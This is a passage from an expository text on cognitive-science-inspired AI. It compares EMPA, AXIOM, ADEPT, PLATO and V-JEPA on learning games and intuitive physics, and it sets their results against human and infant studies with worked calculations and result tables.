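A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns only which actions tend to bring reward, while a model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses the predictions to plan. MuZero is model-based, but its internal state could take any form that helped prediction. In what Tsividis and colleagues call theory-based reinforcement learning, the model has to be an intuitive theory, a causal account of physical objects, agents with goals and how they interact, of the kind that Spelke and others attribute to infants. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues apply the same idea to brain scans of people learning Atari-style games.

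EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) states its theories in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, a small language for writing Atari-like games. This commits it to several assumptions:

- Everything on the screen belongs to a class, and all members of a class behave alike.
- The members of a class stay still, move at random, fly like projectiles, or chase or avoid other objects.
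- Objects affect one another only by touching, and the same contact always has the same effect. There are 14 kinds of effect, including blocking, destroying, cloning and teleporting. An effect can depend on what the player is carrying.
- The player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class falls to zero.

EMPA infers the rest from play: how each class moves, what happens when two classes touch, and which object counts decide whether the game is won or lost. Ten classes allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA starts with a uniform prior over these games and assigns zero probability to any game that its language cannot describe. The designers also specified which object EMPA controls and which objects are walls, though they say it could have learned both with more computation.

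One of the test games is a version of Zelda, in which the player must pick up a key and reach a door without touching dangerous creatures, in this case spiders. EMPA stands still for the first 15 steps. It first predicts that the spiders move at random, then revises this as it sees where they go. Next it lists the pairs of object classes that it has not yet seen touch. Under its assumptions, one contact reveals most of what there is to know about a pair, so each missing contact becomes a goal. EMPA simulates sequences of actions in its most probable theory, usually up to about a thousand imagined states, and carries out one that reaches a goal. If the real game departs from the prediction in a way that matters, EMPA plans again.

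After several dozen steps, EMPA has learned that walls block the player and that touching a spider is fatal, and it plans routes to the key and the door that avoid the spiders. Once it picks up the key, EMPA is again uncertain about what happens when the player touches each object, since a player with a key might be able to walk through walls or survive a spider. After another hundred steps or so, it has learned that the key only changes what happens at the door. On the next level, where the same objects are in different places, EMPA can plan a winning route immediately.

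### Learning from four collisions

A small calculation shows why classes of object save so much experience. Suppose that touching a spider can have three outcomes: the player gains a point, nothing happens, or the player dies. Give each outcome one imaginary count, like the imaginary marbles in the earlier example. After n collisions, of which k had a particular outcome, the probability that the next one has it too is

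(1 + k) / (3 + n)

The probability of death starts at 1/3. If four collisions all kill the player, it rises to (1 + 4) / (3 + 4) = 5/7, or about 0.71, and the probability of each other outcome falls to 1/7. AXIOM learns about rewards in much the same way, starting with a count of one for each possible reward.

EMPA needs fewer collisions because it assumes effects never vary. Suppose a rule assigns probability 1 − ε to an outcome that fits it and a small probability ε to one that does not. With three equally likely rules, a single death raises the probability of the correct one from 1/3 to (1 − ε) / (1 + ε), or 0.98 if ε is 0.01. When a later contact breaks a rule, EMPA searches for a condition that would explain the exception, such as carrying a key, and never treats the effect as random. It therefore learns very quickly in games with fixed rules, but would draw wrong conclusions in games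 without them. Tsividis and colleagues suggest a hierarchical Bayesian version that could learn when effects are random.

In both calculations, the learner applies what it learns from four deaths or one to every spider on the screen, including those it has never met. Suppose a learner instead has no types of object and keeps a separate record for each place. The 210-by-160-pixel screen in AXIOM's games divides into 336 squares of 10 by 10 pixels. If the four deaths happened in four different squares, the learner's estimate in each of those is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 1/2. In the other 332 squares it is still 1/3. To reach 5/7 across the screen, the learner would need four collisions in every square, or 1,344 in all, and another 1,344 for the next kind of creature.

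Convolutional networks do better than this but can still be slow to learn which objects are dangerous. In the EMPA experiments, people and EMPA touched a deadly kind of object only a handful of times, while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning typically did so hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid it.

### EMPA, people and deep reinforcement learning

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games. They took 17 from a competition for game-playing programs, wrote ten more in a similar style, and made up to four variants of each by changing the objects, the rules or the way to win. They recruited 300 people, each of whom played six games, so 20 people played each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with the colours shuffled between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a door by how it looked.

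The main measure combined how much of a game a player finished with how fast:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games. It beat people on about two thirds of them, though in one game it never got past the first level. Deep reinforcement learning systems, which use neural networks, were far less efficient. DDQN, a descendant of the Atari system that Marcus contrasted with AlphaZero, had up to a million steps per game. It was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. A more advanced relative called Rainbow did no better on average. In a puzzle called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000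 steps for the first two levels and never solved the others.

These ratios overstate how much the assumption of objects helps. DDQN worked from pixels, while EMPA was given a list of objects and did not have to find them in an image. People generally finished a game within 1,000 actions, when DDQN and Rainbow are still exploring at random. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they used the networks to measure how much could be gained from building in human-like abilities, not as a serious alternative account of human learning. They put the gain at up to a thousandfold.

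The comparison with people is more informative, but it involves adults rather than infants. The players had a lifetime of experience with objects, and many had presumably played other video games. Tsividis and colleagues attribute the biases people bring to a game to "evolution, development and culture" and leave open how much each contributes. EMPA therefore supports the claim that such knowledge is enough for fast learning, whether or not any of it is innate.

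The researchers also tested versions of EMPA with parts removed. Some versions replaced its deliberate exploration with random actions that became less frequent over time. Others lacked parts of the planner, such as the rewards for partial progress towards a goal and for moving closer to an object that matters. All these versions kept the full vocabulary of objects, contacts and goals, yet many of them failed about as many games as DDQN. In games where the player must do several things in order before any reward arrives, an agent with the right concepts can still fail because it never completes an early step, such as reaching a key. Nobody ran the opposite test, in which EMPA would keep its exploration and planner but lose the object vocabulary. Such a version would be hard to build, because the goals used in both exploration and planning are defined in terms of objects.

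### AXIOM finds its own objects

AXIOM comes from the AI company VERSES and several universities. It removes one of EMPA's advantages by starting from pixels, and it uses no neural networks. Instead it relies on mixture models, which explain data as coming from a number of clusters, each with its own average and spread. AXIOM has four of them:

- **Objects.** The designers fixed the assumptions that every pixel belongs to one object and that an object has a position, a colour, a width and a height. AXIOM estimates how many objects there are and the values for each.
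- **Types.** Objects with similar colours and shapes count as the same type. AXIOM estimates how many types there are and what they look like.
- **Motions.** An object's movement consists of simple stretches, such as falling or sliding, and each follows a linear rule. AXIOM learns a library of these, which all objects share.
- **Interactions.** An object's next motion, and any reward, depend on its type, place and speed, on the player's action, and on the nearest other object if that is close enough. AXIOM learns which situations lead to which results.

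The designers set only a maximum for the number of clusters (32 objects and 500 motions, for example). For each new frame, AXIOM assigns the pixels to objects, identifies the objects' types, and checks how well the existing clusters fit the frame. If none fits well enough, it adds a cluster. It then updates the averages and counts of the clusters it used, without storing the frame.

New clusters are at first tied to particular events. If the player misses a ball near the left edge and loses a point, AXIOM records a loss there. A miss further along creates another cluster. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tests whether it can merge pairs of interaction clusters without making its predictions of rewards and motions worse. After enough mergers, it predicts a lost point wherever the ball gets past, including places where this has never happened. The designers gave AXIOM the types and distances with which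 such a general rule can be stated, and a procedure for finding it, but did not tell it that the rules of a game are the same all over the screen.

To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 possible plans, each 32 steps long, and runs each of them three times. It scores a plan as

score = Σ 0.99ᵗ × (rewardₜ + 0.1 × informationₜ)

where t counts the steps from 0 to 31, rewardₜ is the reward it expects at step t, and informationₜ measures how much it expects to learn there about the game. The factor 0.99ᵗ makes later steps count slightly less. AXIOM carries out the first action of the best plan, looks at the result and begins again.

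AXIOM's objects differ from the ones that Spelke attributes to infants. Infants hardly use colour to keep track of a hidden object, while AXIOM relies on it to tell types of object apart. When the designers recoloured everything halfway through a game, AXIOM treated familiar objects as new, and its scores often fell before recovering. The designers also did not build in object permanence. They set the probability that a vanished object reappears by itself to zero, though AXIOM also tracks how long an object has been missing and can learn when to expect it back. An infant in the drawbridge experiment seems to start from the opposite assumption. The question hardly arises for EMPA, because it receives the complete state of the game at every step.

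### AXIOM's results

The designers wrote ten new games for AXIOM, with the help of a language model, and called the set Gameworld 10k because the agent has only 10,000 steps to learn each one. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which is model-free, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game. Both are deep learning systems known for needing little data. The table gives the total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are for two altered versions of AXIOM, one that does not merge clusters and one that does not value information.

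| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No merging | No information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
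| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. Its averages were the lowest in Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it matched or beat the others in every game. The largest gaps were in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely in two dimensions to collect some things and avoid others. With ten times as many steps, BBF reached AXIOM's level in Hunt, while DreamerV3 still made no progress. In Gold, both learned something but levelled off below AXIOM. Within 100,000 steps, more experience therefore made up for the missing structure in one of the four combinations of system and game.

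The version without merging scored much lower in the same two games, with 45 instead of 190 in Gold and 48 instead of 206 in Hunt. It still had objects, types and distances, but it could no longer combine what it learned in different places. Of the systems in either study, it is the closest to the learner that keeps a separate record for each square. The lower scores suggest that much of AXIOM's advantage in these games comes from applying a rule across the whole screen.

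Dropping the information term raised the average in eight of the ten games, although several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. By contrast, agents without deliberate exploration did badly in EMPA's games. The games explain some of this difference, since many of EMPA's give no reward until the player has done several things in the right order, while most of AXIOM's reward or punish the player often. The score of −7 in Cross, the best in its row, is also misleading, because the agent without the information term stopped trying to cross the busy road after its first few collisions.

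In another version, the designers chose by hand, for each game, the distance at which objects interact. This raised the score in nearly every game, because AXIOM no longer had to use steps learning the distance. The result illustrates both Sutton's remark that built-in knowledge helps in the short run and his complaint that it relies on human tuning.

The study's games were designed for people to solve within minutes, but the study reports no human scores. So there is evidence of learning at a human pace only for EMPA.

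### Games built from the agent's own vocabulary

The main objection to both results is that the tests suit the agents. The researchers wrote EMPA's theories in a subset of the language used to write the games, so EMPA's hypotheses included a correct description of nearly every game before it started playing. AXIOM's games contain single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and seldom interact, as AXIOM assumes. A strong bias does no harm when it is correct, and in these games it was correct by design. AlphaZero was also given the rules, but it played existing games such as chess, which DeepMind had not designed.

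Tsividis and colleagues concede much of this. They call it an open question whether their approach would work as well in environments that match the agent's hypotheses less closely, and they expect it would need a richer language to do so. They defend the approach by saying that they were trying to explain how people learn given what people already know, not how a machine could start from nothing. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, defend such games as a way to approximate the complexity of the real world while keeping experimental control.

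VERSES argues that the match is deliberate. Atari games contain accidental quirks that force researchers to abandon their assumptions about objects or patch them with special cases. Gameworld replaces these quirks with regular physical and causal behaviour to test whether core priors give an agent human-like efficiency. This fairly tests whether a correct assumption reduces the experience an agent needs, but it cannot show how often the assumption is correct, and an agent would meet greater irregularities elsewhere than it does in Atari. VERSES also says that Gameworld is directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that other people designed. Success on those games would answer the objection better than any score on Gameworld.

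The human results weaken the objection a little. Nobody gave the 300 players the description language, yet they learned most of the games in a few hundred steps, so their expectations must have suited the games too. That may be because people design games for other people. A stricter test would break the assumptions that people and EMPA share, for example by letting objects affect one another at a distance, and compare how much the two slow down. If people adapted easily where EMPA failed, EMPA's vocabulary would be too rigid to be a good model of theirs.

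### Letting a language model propose the structure

Another response is to stop writing the vocabulary by hand. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory languages of earlier systems as restrictive. Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, who had worked on EMPA, also worked on this paper. Newer agents express their theories as ordinary computer programs, which can describe far more than a fixed list of collisions, and use a language model to suggest candidate programs. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that builds a Python program to explain what it has seen. In grid worlds, it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach beyond grids by combining many small programs into one model.

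Ahmed and colleagues' agent, TheoryCoder, still depended on people for its most general concepts. A successor published in 2026 has a language model propose these as well, from the agent's own experience, and keeps the useful ones for later tasks. This is a step towards what Heins and colleagues say AXIOM lacks. They engineered its core priors and would like a machine to discover them.

A language model can suggest keys, doors and enemies because it has trained on a huge amount of human writing and code, some of it about games. The built-in structure is now in weights that nobody can easily read, instead of a list that a designer could print out. An agent that uses such a model may need only a few steps in a new game, but its total experience is far greater than EMPA's or any child's. It is therefore stronger evidence that structured theories are useful than that a learner needs them from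 the start.

Other researchers get the knowledge from games themselves. *IPR-1* (2026) describes an agent pretrained on more than 1,000 games. The agent uses a learned model to predict what will happen next, and these predictions improve the choices of a network trained on images and text. It improved with more training games and could play games it had never seen. This supports the view that broad experience can supply much of what EMPA's designers wrote down. But the agent's designers still added by hand a code for actions based on their physical effects, so that what the agent learned in one game could apply to the next.

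## Physics models that are given objects in advance

EMPA and AXIOM play two-dimensional games made of coloured shapes, whereas an infant in the drawbridge experiment watches solid objects in three dimensions, one of which passes out of sight. Researchers tested two models, ADEPT (2019) and PLATO (2022), on tasks adapted from infant experiments of this kind. Both models have a built-in assumption that a scene consists of separate objects, but the rest of what is built in and what is learned is nearly reversed between them. ADEPT has the laws of motion built in and learns to find objects in an image, while PLATO receives the outline of every object and learns how objects behave.

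### A game engine in the head

People can see at a glance that a stack of dishes is about to fall. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people do this by running a rough simulation, similar to the physics engine that works out how things fall and collide in a video game. A physics engine starts from a list of objects and their positions, applies simple physical rules over many short time steps, and shows where everything ends up. An observer cannot see exactly where each object is, so Battaglia and colleagues ran their engine many times, shifting the objects slightly and adding a small random push each time.

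The researchers tested the idea with 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks. Thirteen people rated on a seven-point scale whether each tower would fall, and the model's answer was the average share of blocks that fell across its runs. The model's answers correlated at 0.92 with the average ratings. With the shifts and pushes removed, the engine predicted what would really happen, but the correlation dropped to 0.64. One tower was so delicately balanced that it would stand, although almost any small shift would bring it down. Both people and the noisy simulation rated it among the least stable. The researchers chose the amounts of noise that best fitted the ratings, though nearby values also gave high correlations.

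Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, extended the idea to infants. They suggested that evolution could supply the general design of a game engine, which infants then "program" through experience. Game engines take shortcuts to keep up with the player, and some of these shortcuts resemble puzzling findings about infants. For example, an engine stores a detailed shape for displaying an object and a much cruder body for calculating its collisions. In a well-known experiment, a toy duck and a toy truck emerge in turn from opposite sides of a screen, which then drops to reveal only one toy. One-year-olds are surprised, but ten-month-olds are not, even though they can tell a duck from a truck when both are in view. If infants track hidden objects by their crude bodies, they would represent the two toys in much the same way.

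In *Mind Games*, Ullman and colleagues think infants may start with only part of a physics engine, namely objects and something like forces, and then learn the details. Young infants expect a box to stay up if it touches its support anywhere, and they start to take the box's shape into account only at about twelve and a half months.

There is still no strong consensus on the hypothesis, according to Ullman's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Intuitive Physics*. The main alternative is that people use quick rules, such as "tall towers fall", and some researchers now think that people combine rules with simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations but points out that sufficiently general rules might account for them equally well.

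AI designers can use a physics engine that represents objects even if people turn out not to reason with one. Ullman and colleagues describe PhysNet, a Facebook network trained on many thousands of pictures of block towers. It became better than people at judging whether a tower would fall, but it did not generalise well to towers with more blocks. They attribute this to PhysNet having learned patterns of pixels, whereas an engine that represents blocks can add another one.

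### How ADEPT works

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, turned the hypothesis into a system that watches video. Spelke and Tenenbaum were among the authors. ADEPT (Approximate Derenderer, Extended Physics, and Tracking) repeats five steps:

1. **Describe the objects.** One neural network divides the image into segments. Another estimates the type, size, position, velocity and rotation of each. ADEPT has only two types of object, thin slabs for screens and ellipsoids for everything else, so a toy rabbit becomes an egg-shaped lump.
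2. **Predict.** A physics engine moves the objects forward with some random variation. Very occasionally, it also makes an object appear, vanish or abruptly change velocity.
3. **Track many hypotheses.** ADEPT runs many versions of the scene at once. Each version, or particle, has a weight that represents how probable it is.
4. **Compare.** ADEPT checks the silhouettes in each particle against those in the next image. Particles that fit well gain weight, and copies of them replace those that fit badly.
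5. **Score the surprise.** An image is surprising if the particles, taken together, gave it a low probability.

The last step follows the formula

surpriseₜ = −log Σ wₘ p(oₜ | sₘ)

where the sum runs over the particles m, wₘ is a particle's weight, sₘ is the scene according to that particle, and oₜ is the description of the objects in the new image. The score for a whole video is its most surprising moment.

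Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen. In particles with 99% of the weight, the ball is still behind the screen, and in those with the remaining 1%, it has vanished through one of the engine's rare exceptions. Each particle gives a probability of 0.9 to a view that matches it and 0.001 to one that does not. If the screen drops and the ball is there, the total probability is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.89, and the surprise (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is 0.12. If the ball is gone, the probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.01, and the surprise is 4.6.

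The particles without a ball then rise from 1% of the weight to about 90%, and ADEPT can track the rest of the scene correctly. If the rare exceptions had a prior of zero instead of a very low one, every particle would still contain a ball.

ADEPT learned only how to describe objects. Its physics engine supplied the knowledge that they persist, move along continuous paths and block one another. ADEPT's success could therefore show that such knowledge is enough to produce surprise at the right moments, but not where an infant gets it.

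### ADEPT's results

Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT's perception networks on 1,000 videos of moving objects and tested the system on 1,512 others. The test videos covered eight scenarios from infant research, including the drawbridge, and contained only objects that had not appeared in training. Each system's score was the share of matched pairs in which it gave the impossible video the higher surprise value, so guessing would give 50%. ADEPT averaged 79% and did better than chance in every scenario. Three neural networks that did not represent separate objects averaged 63%, 57% and 47%.

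The comparison put those networks at a disadvantage because they had to learn all their physics from the same 1,000 videos, in which objects never collided. They therefore had little chance to learn that one solid object stops another. One of them nevertheless scored 84% on the full drawbridge scenario, compared with 73% for ADEPT, probably because it detected some other difference between the possible and impossible videos.

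ADEPT's mistakes often came from its coarse descriptions. In one drawbridge video, it underestimated how far the screen had turned, so the box could still have been underneath and the surprise stayed low. In another scenario, an object ended up on the wrong side of a wall. ADEPT treated this as a small error in measuring position because its comparison did not account for the wall.

The researchers also asked 60 adults to rate how surprising 64 of the videos were. ADEPT came close to the adults in six of the eight scenarios. The reviewer who summed up the paper for NeurIPS (2019), which published it, wanted a better justification for using adults in a study about infants. The objection is fair, since adults and infants could both find a vanishing cube surprising, but for different reasons.

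### How PLATO works

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO (Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects), a DeepMind model made of two modules trained one after the other.

The perception module receives each video frame and up to eight masks, which mark the pixels that belong to each object. The masks come from the software that generated the video, so they are always correct. One network compresses the visible part of each object into a code of 16 numbers, and another redraws the object from its code. Training makes the redrawing more accurate. Some of the numbers came to represent properties such as height above the ground or shape, although nobody specified what they should stand for.

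The dynamics predictor learns how the codes change. It keeps a separate memory for each object but uses the same weights for all of them, as a convolutional layer uses the same weights across an image. At each frame, it computes how each object affects the others and predicts all the codes for the next frame. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual codes. Ullman lists PLATO among the alternatives to mental simulation although, like a simulation, it predicts a scene one step at a time. Unlike ADEPT, PLATO has no hand-written physics.

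To measure surprise, Piloto and colleagues turned the predicted codes back into an image, added up the squared errors over all the pixels, and then added up the totals for all the frames. They compared impossible and possible videos with

relative surprise = (I − P) / (I + P)

where I is the surprise at the impossible videos and P the surprise at the possible ones. ADEPT's measure depends on the probability of what it sees, while PLATO's depends on how far a single prediction is from the actual picture.

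A measure based on pixels could easily mislead, because one video may be harder to predict than another. The researchers dealt with this by splicing videos. For example, they might take two possible videos in which a curtain hides a row of objects and then rises, with the objects arranged differently in each. The two videos look identical while the curtain is down, so swapping their second halves at that point produces two impossible videos, in which the objects seem to change behind the curtain. The possible and impossible pairs contain exactly the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so a model must use information from earlier frames to tell them apart.

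### Five concepts and a model without objects

Piloto and colleagues tested five concepts, with 5,000 sets of four videos for each. PLATO passed a set if its total surprise at the two impossible videos was greater than at the two possible ones. The researchers also trained two "flat" models, which replaced the separate object codes with a single code for the whole scene. The small flat model's code had 16 numbers, and the large one's had 128, as many as PLATO's eight codes combined. The large model's predictor also had about four million more weights than PLATO's. The table shows the share of sets that each model passed, averaged over five training runs.

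| Concept | Example of an impossible video | PLATO | Small flat model | Large flat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball goes behind one pillar and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap | 89% | 55% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | A ball bounces off a block in the wrong direction | 73% | 45% | 69% |
| Object persistence | A plank falls on a box and ends up flat on the floor | 68% | 50% | 51% |
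| Solidity | A block falls through the bottom of a container | 72% | 37% | 50% |
| Unchangeableness | Objects change position, colour or shape behind a curtain | 66% | 54% | 49% |

PLATO did better than chance on all five concepts. The large flat model came close to PLATO only on directional inertia, where nothing is hidden, and its results there varied widely between runs. PLATO still failed about a third of the sets for persistence and unchangeableness. Its relative surprise was also small, ranging from 0.044 for continuity to 0.007 for unchangeableness, which means that its prediction error was roughly 9% and 1.4% higher for the impossible videos. However, a large difference is unlikely when most of the frames are equally predictable in the possible and impossible videos.

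The complete training set contained 300,000 clips of two seconds each, or about 167 hours. The clips showed balls rolling, blocks falling, curtains dropping and containers landing on things, but never the exact events in the tests. With an untrained dynamics predictor, PLATO passed 50% of the sets, which is chance. After training on 50,000 clips, or 28 hours, it passed 75%, and more clips brought no clear improvement.

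The figure of 28 hours attracted attention because infants of two and a half months, who already react to some impossible events, have been awake for far longer. But it covers only the clips used to train the dynamics predictor. The perception module had already trained on frames from all 300,000 clips. The predictor also trained on 128 clips per step for 1.3 million steps, so it processed each of its 50,000 clips more than 3,000 times, which adds up to about ten years of video. In DeepMind's summary of the work, Piloto and colleagues rule out a like-for-like comparison with infants because their videos were limited and synthetic.

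They then tested PLATO on three of ADEPT's eight scenarios without further training. These contained unfamiliar objects, such as rabbits and bowling pins, and a drawbridge that swung up as well as down. PLATO's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 97% of pairs for the full drawbridge event, 79% for a shorter version and 77% for an object that seemed to pass through a wall. So what it had learned also applied to shapes that were not in its training videos.

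The drawbridge scores are weaker evidence that a model needs objects. ADEPT's videos do not have matching frames, and a network without objects scored 84% and 81% on the same two scenarios in the earlier study. The wall scenario is more informative because no network without objects did reliably better than chance on it in that study.

### What PLATO was given and what it learned

PLATO was given masks that correctly divided each scene into objects, even when the objects were touching or standing still, so it did not have to learn to find them. The masks came in a list whose order stayed the same throughout a video, so a mask's position identified its object from one frame to the next. When a ball rolled behind a curtain and came out again, its mask returned to the same place in the list. PLATO had to learn that the ball would reappear, and where, but not that it was the same ball. Infants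 have no such list, and the experiments on continuity and persistence are in large part tests of whether they treat the two sightings as one object.

Piloto and colleagues acknowledge that PLATO had "privileged information", but note that other researchers have developed ways to find and track objects in video without labels, which a later version could use. They also argue that the masks alone cannot explain the results, because PLATO performed at chance before its dynamics predictor was trained. This shows that PLATO's knowledge of how objects behave came from training. But a predictor with random weights would fail with or without masks, so comparing PLATO before and after training does not show how much the masks helped. A better test would retrain PLATO with less accurate masks, or with their order shuffled whenever an object was hidden.

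The flat models lacked masks, separate codes, tracking and a way to compute how one object affects another, so their failure shows only that these components help as a group. Piloto and colleagues did remove one component on its own, the memory that the dynamics predictor carries from frame to frame. The altered model could still look back at all the earlier frames, and it did better than the flat models. But it performed poorly on the tests of persistence and unchangeableness, in which objects stay hidden longest.

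The researchers suspect that separate objects help by discouraging a model from learning regularities that hold only in its training videos. In unpublished early work, they trained both kinds of model on videos much more like the tests, and the gap between them was considerably smaller. If this is right, building in objects matters most when a learner meets something unlike its past experience, much as built-in symmetry helped with orientations missing from the training data.

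Susan Hespos, a developmental psychologist who co-wrote the commentary *Can a computer think like a baby?* (2022), thought PLATO supported the idea of innate knowledge. In Intagliata's podcast *This Artificial Intelligence Learns like a Baby*, she concluded that "learning from experience goes far. But only so far." In *AI Learns What an Infant Knows about the Physical World*, she told Scientific American that babies are born with imperfect knowledge and then build on it, "just like this computer model".

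PLATO had to learn solidity, persistence and continuity from its videos, although Spelke includes all three in the object system that infants inherit. Empiricists can therefore cite PLATO as evidence that much of this system is learnable. In The Conversation in 2022, Hespos overstated PLATO's innate knowledge by describing the model as having infants' expectations built in, such as that two objects should not pass through each other. That description fits ADEPT better.

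Nativists can reply that the learning depended on having objects to begin with. There is some evidence that infants represent objects early. Ullman and colleagues cite experiments in which even newborns grouped parts that moved together into one object, but not parts at rest. This ability provides much less than PLATO's masks did. Piloto and colleagues claim only that visual learning is enough to acquire these concepts if a learner already represents objects, and they do not present PLATO as a model of how children develop.

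These results also leave open whether a machine needs to be given objects at all. The flat models were small and trained on about a week of synthetic video. V-JEPA, a later network with no built-in objects, passed similar tests after training on far more video of ordinary scenes.

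## Physics learned from video, including a child's own view

V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained on ordinary video, has neither PLATO's masks nor ADEPT's built-in laws of motion. In February 2025, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that it could still distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They concluded that core knowledge does not have to be hardwired. Yann LeCun, Marcus's opponent in the 2017 debate, was one of the researchers.

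### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

V-JEPA's training is self-supervised, which means that it needs no labels because the network predicts one part of a video from another. Each training clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. Software hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an array of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this array to predict the representation of the hidden part. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to supply the correct answer. Training lowers

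error = Σ |predicted number − actual number|

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the representation of the hidden part.

An encoder that gave every clip the same representation would make this error zero and learn nothing. To discourage this, the copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's, so they change slowly. Predicting representations lets the encoder leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, whereas a network that predicts pixels is penalised for getting them wrong.

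The designers fixed the architecture (a vision transformer), the method for hiding blocks of the video, and the goal of predicting representations. The network had to learn everything about objects from video.

Garrido and colleagues measure surprise as prediction error. They show the trained V-JEPA network the first few frames of a short window of video, and it predicts the representation of the rest. Suppose a ball has rolled behind a screen and the screen then drops. If a representation were three numbers, the network might predict (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). If the ball is there, the real frames might give (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), and the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. If the ball has vanished, they might give (0.3, 0.1, 0.7), and the surprise is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.2. The window slides along the video, and the video's score is the average surprise over all positions. V-JEPA passes a pair of videos, one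 possible and one impossible, if the impossible one has the higher score.

### V-JEPA's scores on three tests

Garrido and colleagues used three existing sets of videos. IntPhys contains simulated scenes that test whether a model expects objects to persist, move continuously and keep their shape. GRASP, also simulated, covers ten properties, including gravity, support and collisions. InfLevel shows real objects filmed in a laboratory. V-JEPA passed 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models of the time that accept video did only slightly better than networks with random weights.

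Untrained networks are a better baseline than chance (50%) because some pairs in GRASP differ in incidental ways that even a network with random weights can detect. The table compares trained and untrained versions of a slightly smaller V-JEPA, averaged over five training runs, on the properties where training made a reliable difference.

| Property | Test | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
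| Permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Constant shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training did not reliably improve performance on solidity, collisions or constant colour in GRASP, or on solidity or gravity in InfLevel. A memory limit can explain the InfLevel failures. V-JEPA can process only a few seconds of video at a time, and those videos make sense only to a viewer who remembers an earlier clip, which shows, for example, whether a container has a bottom. Its failures on solidity and collisions in GRASP are harder to attribute to such a limit. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects seldom interact in the training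 videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they affect one another. Solidity belongs to Spelke's object system, and the drawbridge experiment depends on it. The claim that core knowledge need not be hardwired is therefore much better supported for permanence than for solidity.

The smaller V-JEPA had trained on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials that would take about 15 years to watch. To see whether it needed that much video, the researchers retrained it on a random 0.1% of the collection, or 128 hours. It still passed more than 70% of the pairs for every property in IntPhys. However, the total amount of training stayed the same, equivalent to 30 years of viewing, so the network saw each video about 2,000 times. The kind of video mattered more than the amount. When the network was trained on short clips of people performing simple actions, such as throwing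 or uncovering something, it scored almost at chance.

The researchers also set how many frames the network saw before predicting, using whichever number gave the best score for each property. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that infants get no such help. With the same number for every test, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

### A harder test

Meta's laboratory then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,416 videos made in a game engine, with realistic scenery and moving shadows. Objects stay out of sight for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away and back. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path, and a brick obstacle blocks its way in two of the four videos. The ball can change direction only if the obstacle is there, and can roll straight on only if it is not.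 A model therefore cannot pass by always treating one movement as more surprising.

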